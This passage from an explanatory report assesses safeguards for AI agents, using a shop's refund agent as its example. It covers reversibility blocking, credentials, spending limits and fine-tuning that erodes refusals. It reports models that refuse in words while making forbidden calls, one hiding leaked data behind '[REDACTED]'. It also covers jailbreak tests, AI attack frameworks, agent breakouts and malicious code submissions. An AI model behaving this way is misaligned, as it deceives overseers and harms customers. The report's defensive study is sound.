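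The extra time seems tolerable. Chen and colleagues built Cordon along similar lines, with working copies of files and an outbox for messages. On 45 risky tasks where the user approved every request, Cordon raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

### Blocking calls that have no inverse

A stricter option is to refuse any call that the agent could not reverse. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a system that looks for a way back before each call that would change something. A person first writes down, for each tool, what could reverse it and how confident they are in that, as a weight *w* between 0 and 1. POLAR turns this into a score:

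| How the call can be reversed | Score | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | *w* | Restoring a saved address |
| Inverse that works under a condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Restoring it before the parcel leaves |
| Compensation with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Cancelling an order for a fee |
| None, because the call uses something up | 0 | Redeeming a single-use voucher |
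| None, because the call has an outside effect | 0 | Sending a refund or an email |

If reversing a call takes several steps, POLAR uses the lowest score among them. It blocks any call that scores below 0.80. With *w* at 0.95, a cancellation that loses 10% scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and is blocked.

The team tested POLAR with six models on the three parts of τ²-bench. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1.

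| Model | Shop | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.10 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron-9B | −0.03 | +0.11 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −0.03 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.24 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

POLAR improved eight of the 18 results. The clear gains were all for weaker models on airline tasks, and several of the small differences could be due to chance. On shop tasks, it made five of the six models worse. It blocked 150 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B to process a return, many of which were probably legitimate customer requests.

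Even the airline gains may not come from judging reversibility. Kang and colleagues tested a version that recognised only exact inverses. The airline has none, so this version refused practically every change. It scored 0.087 higher than the unprotected agent, while the full system scored 0.080 higher in the same set of tests. Weak agents probably made so many bad changes to bookings that blocking nearly all changes helped. The score measures completed tasks, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the study can't show how much damage POLAR prevented.

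A refund scores zero under these rules, so a refund agent behind POLAR's strict setting could never issue one. The fact that a call can't be undone is a good reason to hold it or show it to a clerk, but a poor reason to refuse it. POLAR has a milder setting that asks the user to confirm, but the team had no reliable results for it.

### Limiting the damage in advance

The remaining safeguards limit the damage a bad call can do, whether or not anyone can reverse the call. They address cases like the PocketOS deletion.

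The narrowest useful credential for the refund agent would allow only refunds, so the agent could not pay a supplier or change the shop's bank details. This would still leave the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it, because the shop's key is valid for every order, including those that don't belong to the customer in the chat. Surapani and colleagues therefore favour checking each call when the agent makes it, rather than relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

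If a payment company doesn't offer keys that narrow, the shop can write a small service that holds the broad key and accepts only refunds for the signed-in customer's orders. The service takes time to build and is one more thing that can break. Narrow permissions also block legitimate work that nobody planned for, and staff under pressure may respond by issuing a broader key.

A separate test environment protects live data only if its credentials don't work on the live system. The developers should test the refund agent with invented customers and a payment key that cannot move money, on a machine that holds no live keys. The shop then has to maintain two sets of systems and keep them similar. Some faults will still go unnoticed until the agent goes live because of differences between the two.

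A dry run shows what a call would do without making the change. Patil and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, offer dry runs for some operations. They suggest that more APIs should let users preview an agent's changes before approving them. A dry run of a refund could return the customer's name, the amount and the total already refunded on the order, which is most of what a clerk needs. The dry run adds a call and a delay to every refund. The order can also change between the preview and the real call, so the service should check it again before sending the money. Someone must also confirm that the preview itself is harmless, because the database comparison described in an earlier section sounded like a preview but wiped live tables.

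Spending limits need to cover more than single calls, because a ceiling of £100 per refund doesn't stop 50 refunds of £99. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. For the shop, the most valuable limit is that the refunds on an order can never add up to more than the customer paid. This blocks both a £400 refund for a £40 kettle and a second £40 refund on the same order. The only drawback is that a clerk has to handle any extra goodwill payment. The total must include refunds that the payment company hasn't confirmed yet, or a lost reply could let a duplicate through.

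An hourly limit protects against errors spread over many orders. At the volumes in the previous section, the agent refunds about £47,000 a day, or just under £2,000 an hour if it runs 24 hours a day. If the host pauses refunds at £4,000 an hour until a clerk has reviewed them, a sudden run of bad refunds can't cost more than £4,000 in any hour. The limit would also stop legitimate refunds on the day after a product recall, and a thief who took £500 an hour would probably stay under it.

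Backups are the last resort for recovering lost data. No key that the agent could find should be able to delete or overwrite them, so they belong in a separate account with its own credentials. The shop pays for the storage and for the staff time to practise restoring the data. When it restores from a backup, it also loses whatever changed since the last copy, which could be a full day's records with nightly backups or an hour's with hourly ones.

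The shop has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice damage. If it deletes them after 30 days and a customer reports a corrupted record 40 days after the error, every remaining copy contains that error. Keeping backups for longer also means holding more old personal data that a thief could steal. Restoring a full backup erases everything done since it was made, as the file experiments showed on a small scale. The shop should therefore use the saved value to correct a single wrong address, and reserve the backup for when the whole table is lost.

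## What changes when a model has fewer restrictions

A refund limit enforced in code works the same way whichever model writes the calls. Other safeguards depend on the model or its supplier, and the shop could lose some of them by retraining its model or switching to an open-weight one. People call a model "unrestricted" for different reasons, and the effect on the refund agent depends on the reason.

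### Four restrictions, and what publishing the weights removes

Developers train most models to refuse some requests, and the model's weights store this behavior. A provider that runs a closed model on its own servers can also monitor and block requests, ban customers, withdraw the model, and decide who may retrain it and on what data. The operator sets the host's permissions separately, in other software.

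| Restriction | Closed model | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Customers cannot edit them directly | Present in the original download, but no longer secure |
| Monitoring and the power to cut off access | The provider has both | Gone for any copy that someone runs privately |
| Limits on retraining | The provider sets them | Gone |
| The host's default permissions | The operator sets them | Unchanged |

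*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, stresses that releasing a model's weights permanently reduces the developer's control over it. A developer that discovers a weakness after release cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still monitor its own customers, but a customer it bans can run the same model elsewhere.

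If the shop moved its refund agent to an open-weight model on its own server, a clerk would still have to approve refunds over £50. Most of the open-source hosts and toolkits covered earlier run tool calls without human approval, whether the model is open-weight or closed. But with no provider watching for abuse, the shop would have to do all the monitoring itself.

### How harmless training raised harmful completions

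Retraining can unintentionally make an agent more dangerous. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on ordinary examples of agents completing tasks, with no intent to teach harmful behaviour.

Three of the models were open-weight, with seven to nine billion parameters. The team trained one version of each to use websites and another to act by writing code. They also trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the code examples.

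The team measured competence with 165 harmless tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum, and 124 tasks in a simulated household that the agent controls through code. To measure safety, they used 63 harmful web tasks from WebDojo, a set they built, and harmful code tasks from RedCode-Exec, an existing benchmark. The harmful completion rate is the share of harmful tasks that the agent carries out, and the refusal rate is the share it declines. Each cell below gives the figure before and after training.

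| Model and test | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful completion rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.42% → 22.42% | 23.81% → 61.90% | 31.75% → 7.94% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.45% → 16.97% | 26.98% → 53.97% | 3.17% → 4.76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.03% → 7.27% | 14.29% → 57.14% | 3.17% → 12.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.77% → 71.77% | 43.38% → 66.06% | 15.17% → 2.60% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.58% → 72.58% | 63.29% → 72.39% | 13.70% → 1.48% |
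| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.16% → 85.48% | 58.33% → 86.02% | 6.02% → 3.10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.12% → 70.16% | 30.09% → 41.96% | 40.05% → 37.01% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.80% → 83.87% | 50.23% → 77.82% | 19.86% → 3.15% |

Harmful completions rose in all eight comparisons, and refusals fell in six. Gemini worsened about as much as some of the open-weight models, so a provider's control over retraining did not prevent the problem. A provider that refuses to train on obviously harmful examples would have had no reason to reject these.

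### Competence and willingness

An agent that can barely use a website will fail at harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. Some of the rise in harmful completions is therefore due to agents becoming more capable, and the web results allow a rough estimate of how much.

Before training, Llama completed 15 of the 63 harmful web tasks, refused 20 and did neither in 28. After training, it completed 39, refused five and did neither in 19. Among the tasks it did not refuse, its completion rate rose from 35% to 67%. If it had improved that much but still refused 20 tasks, it would have completed about 29. By this calculation, greater competence accounts for 14 to 19 of the 24 extra completions, depending on which change one counts first, and fewer refusals account for the rest. The estimate assumes that the tasks Llama originally refused were about as difficult as the others.

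The other two open-weight models also completed more harmful tasks on the web test after training. GLM went from 17 to 34 and Qwen from nine to 36. Fewer refusals cannot explain the rise, because refusals went up slightly, from two to three for GLM, which could easily be chance, and from two to eight for Qwen. Before training, both models had mostly failed at harmful tasks rather than refused them.

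The results on code tasks are better evidence that training can weaken refusals. Gemini's refusal rate fell from 19.86% to 3.15%, and all three open-weight models also refused less. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate hardly changed, so most of its extra harmful completions probably came from greater competence at the tasks.

The direction of the findings is more dependable than the exact numbers, because the paper's tables disagree. In the main results, Llama's success on harmless code tasks stayed at 71.77% after training, while its harmful completions rose by 23 points. Another table gives the trained model 84.3% on the same harmless tasks, so this may not be as clean a test as it looks. That table also shows the model completing 76.2% of harmful web tasks and refusing none, while the main results show it completing 61.90% and refusing 7.94%.

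A better design would compare harmless and harmful tasks of similar difficulty on the same websites. WebDojo contains harmless tasks that could be used for this, but the main comparison measures competence on a different and apparently much harder set of tasks.

The result matters more to the shop than the cause. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for the home address of another buyer of the same kettle. An agent that used to fail at the lookup and now succeeds is more dangerous, even if it refuses requests at the same rate. After any retraining, the shop should repeat its tests with both harmful and ordinary requests.

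Training a model on harmful examples about one subject can also make its answers on unrelated subjects more harmful. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that reads images, on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. They then asked it unrelated questions about other images. A second model scored the answers for harmful behaviour from 0 to 100, and the score rose from 1.37 to 70.71.

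Gulati and Raval report a score of 39.12 when only a tenth of the training examples were harmful, but their paper gives the same figure for a different experiment, so one of the two may be an error. They counted the worst of three answers to each question and did not test tool calls. The result is still a reason for the shop to check its chat logs before training on them.

### Restoring refusals with the first words of a reply

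Hahm and colleagues found a possible remedy by looking at how refusals begin. Before training, every refusal Llama gave on the harmful web tasks started with "I cannot". Training made Llama much more likely to begin its response by carrying out the task.

The researchers first had the software begin every reply with "I can't". The trained Llama then refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for an opening that reduces success on harmless tasks less. Another language model proposes five openings in each of 20 rounds. The researchers test each opening on a small set of tasks and score it by adding the success rate on harmless tasks to the refusal rate on harmful ones. They use the best openings to guide later proposals, then put the highest-scoring one at the start of every reply.

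PING, which needs no further training, raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points on the web tasks and 44.6 on the code tasks, and reduced success on harmless tasks by about 1.8 points. These gains are large, but the models still did not refuse many of the harmful code tasks. The trained Llama refused only 35.6% of them with PING, and 39.1% with a separate filter added. Gemini refused 69.5% with PING, and 80.8% with the same filter added.

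The position of the added text also matters. The team could not write the start of a closed model's reply, so they put the text at the end of the user's prompt. With the text in that position, Llama refused 14.3% of the web tasks, compared with 79.4% when the text opened the reply.

Hahm and colleagues also found that openly harmful words in a request still produced a strong signal in the models' internal activity after training. This suggests that the trained models could still recognise many harmful tasks but were less likely to refuse them, which would explain why a few opening words help so much. A shop can use PING to help its agent refuse harmful tasks, but anyone who wants a harmful agent can leave it out.

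### Refusing in words and making the call anyway

Many safety tests count refusals in what a model writes to the user. This can be misleading for an agent. For example, a refund agent could tell a customer that it cannot share another buyer's address while also making an API call that emails the address.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance, employment and law, and planted personal data in the tools' output. Each field had seven requests that the model should have refused. Five used a jailbreak, a wording designed to get around refusals, and two were worded plainly. The researchers varied the instructions in the prompt, the wording of the request and whether a program blocked forbidden calls. Including harmless requests for comparison, the tests produced 17,420 results.

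The table gives the share of the improper requests for which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | With a safety reminder | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

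Adding a few sentences that asked the model to check that an action was authorised made every model safer. Even so, in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs with that reminder, the model refused in its final reply but had attempted a forbidden call. All six models did this at least once. The worst result came from GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged it to use tools. It had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79.3%) in which it refused in writing. Claude's rate was 7.2%.

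Claude's good scores come largely from using tools less. With ordinary instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd improvement when encouraged to use tools also came from making fewer calls. The refund agent has to look up an order in nearly every conversation, so the 11% to 24% range is probably more relevant to it.

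"Forbidden" is also a broad category in this test. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, because the simulated tool returned everything whatever the model asked for. The researchers judged refusals by the model's final reply, after the calls had ended, so in some runs the model may have read the data and then decided not to pass it on. A late refusal still protects the data from the person asking, but it would not stop a refund made with issue_refund, because the money would already have been sent.

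Some individual runs are more worrying than the averages. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the real social security number or password in the API call. A clerk who reviewed only the refund agent's chats would think it had protected the customer. In another run, Claude correctly identified a jailbreak but still requested four live credentials, choosing to "let the access controls handle" the question of permission. A blocking program stopped the request, but a developer who had left that program out because the model usually refuses would have had no protection.

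Blocking forbidden calls did not measurably reduce how often the models attempted them, although the study could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points. Blocking did reduce how often personal data appeared in replies, by 6 to 31 points with ordinary instructions.

Whether a model was open-weight only partly predicted its results. DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight, but with ordinary instructions the closed models GPT-5.2 and Grok did little better than Kimi.

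#### Does training on written refusals help?

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied seven smaller open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a web address and asked it to use the page for one of 296 harmful purposes. The models fetched the page for 7.8% to 89.9% of the requests, depending on the model. In 33.6% of these harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal.

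The team then trained models to refuse the same kinds of request in plain text, without any examples of tool calls. In three of their training runs, the model made fewer harmful calls, but still made some, and it remained able to use the tool for harmless purposes. Training a model to refuse in text can therefore reduce harmful tool calls, but does not reliably prevent them.

Counting only calls would also make Mistral-7B look safer than it is. It fetched the page for 7.8% of harmful requests, but in most of the other cases it gave a harmful answer from memory. In total, 67.2% of its responses were harmful. A test of the refund agent needs to check both the call log and what the agent writes.

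### Refusals in models that read images

An agent that can read images may use tools to enlarge part of a customer's photo of a broken kettle or extract the text on its label. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools affect refusals. They gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images from three safety benchmarks, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools it could use to label the image, zoom in, read text or run code on it.

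With tools, every model failed to refuse a larger share of harmful requests on every benchmark. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points. The share rose from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for closed models. GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest increase, at 12.6 points, and GPT-5.4 had the smallest, at 2.3.

Takehi and colleagues propose two causes: the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and the model focuses on describing what the tools found. Consistent with this, 52.3% of refusals after tool use began by summarising the image, while most refusals without tools began with the refusal itself.

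Failures also became more common as the number of tool calls rose. This is weak evidence about the cause, because complying with a request naturally takes more tool calls than refusing it. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. The failure rate barely changed (34.0% and 34.2%), so the content of the tool results was probably not the main problem. In a second experiment, they repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, which reduced failures by 7.6% on average.

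The shop could easily change its host to repeat the request. But repeating it affects only the final answer, and any call the agent made earlier has already taken effect. The study also scored written answers, so it does not show how often a model that fails to refuse would make a harmful call.

### Misuse of open-weight agents

All of these experiments concern agents whose operators would prefer them to refuse, but criminals can choose a model and a host so that the agent does not refuse. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post of 24 November 2026 by staff at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that run a model in a loop with hacking tools. Security professionals originally built such programs to test their own defences.

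*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most prominent framework is currently Artex, which was reportedly involved in an attack on the European Commission in October. According to the NCSC, the frameworks exploit no new weaknesses, but they search more exhaustively than people do and cost little to run. They also generate a lot of noticeable activity, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen.

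Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, as described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, giving it almost no guidance. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Loui said that older open models such as DeepSeek's can be powerful attack tools in a good framework and that their safeguards are easy to overcome. Johnson does not name the model used in Argentina.

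Earlier in the year, Lawfare judged that open models were helping expert attackers work faster but could not run a whole campaign on request. The Argentine case suggests that this is changing for poorly defended targets, though breaking into one system is not a full campaign.

None of this shows how much of the rise is due to open weights. The NCSC mentions open models and illegal resellers together and gives no figures for either. Resellers sell unauthorised API access to models, so some of the attacks may use closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports 10,848 services running attack frameworks on 8,105 machines, but this is a count of installations, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

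These attacks threaten the shop even if its own agent never misbehaves. The NCSC warns that an agent can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The narrow credentials and limits described in the previous section therefore also protect against other people's agents.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are still ahead of leading open-weight models, but not by much. AISI tested two open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. On the long attacks, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by just under seven months. In 2025, AISI usually measured gaps of six to ten months.

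Refusals had little effect on these tests. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

The size of the gap depends on what one measures:

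- In May, Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag in general capability at four months.
- In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.
- *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests.

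A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly. In July, shortly before Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, the UK and US governments published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. AISI cautions that its own estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

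### Does risk grow with openness?

Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. If a provider learns that criminals are using its closed model to hack hospitals, it can ban them, improve its filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies people have already downloaded. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers get something similar without the safeguards. If the gap is only four to seven months, many organisations will struggle to fix their systems in time.

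Publishing a model's weights also has safety benefits. Nawal and colleagues read a model's internal state as it decided whether to make a call, then altered that state to see whether the decision changed. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the provider gives them access. AISI's research on model transparency also uses open weights. But Nawal's team worked with models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, so getting the benefits of outside scrutiny does not always require publishing the most capable model. However, results from small models may not hold for large ones.

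With an open model, the shop could also protect its customers by keeping their names and addresses on its own server instead of sending them to an AI company. The model would not change without warning, so the shop's test results would stay valid for longer. A provider can update or retire a closed model before the shop has tested the replacement.

The best open models are too large for most shops to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* describes a September report by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, which put the overall gap at about 4.4 months. The same report lists a configuration of at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. The best model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top on a general index. A shop that rents a server for a larger model must again trust another company with its data. The cost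 also keeps the largest models from some amateur criminals, but it is much less of an obstacle for groups that can rent or steal computing power.

Closed models were also involved in the worst accidents described earlier, including the PocketOS deletion and the intrusion at Hugging Face. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, called the test agents' breakout in the summer a "serious reminder" of the risks. These accidents show that closed weights do not make an agent safe to leave alone. It does not follow that open models have fewer accidents, because nobody has comparable rates, and companies may give the most capable closed models the riskiest work.

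When an agent causes an accident, the person or organization running it is often the one able to stop it, rather than the model's provider. In July, an agent in one of AISI's own tests submitted malicious code to a real project. AISI noticed through its security monitoring and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. A shop running an open-weight model on its own server could do the same if it had similar monitoring. The provider's ability to stop the agent matters more when the person running it is causing the harm.

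The evidence that risk grows with openness is therefore much stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Even for misuse, the added risk depends on what attackers can already get. They have older open models, resold access to closed ones and ordinary hacking tools, and the NCSC notes that the current frameworks offer nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain. Publishing another model of similar ability would add little risk.

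A release that goes well beyond the best existing open model gives everyone abilities that were previously available only under a provider's control. A cheaper or smaller model can also add to the risk without being more capable, because more people can run it and attackers can afford more attempts. Releases that each add little can together add a lot over a year, so comparing each new model only with the last one would understate the total. A developer deciding whether to publish should compare its model both with the best open one and with what attackers could do before the recent releases began.
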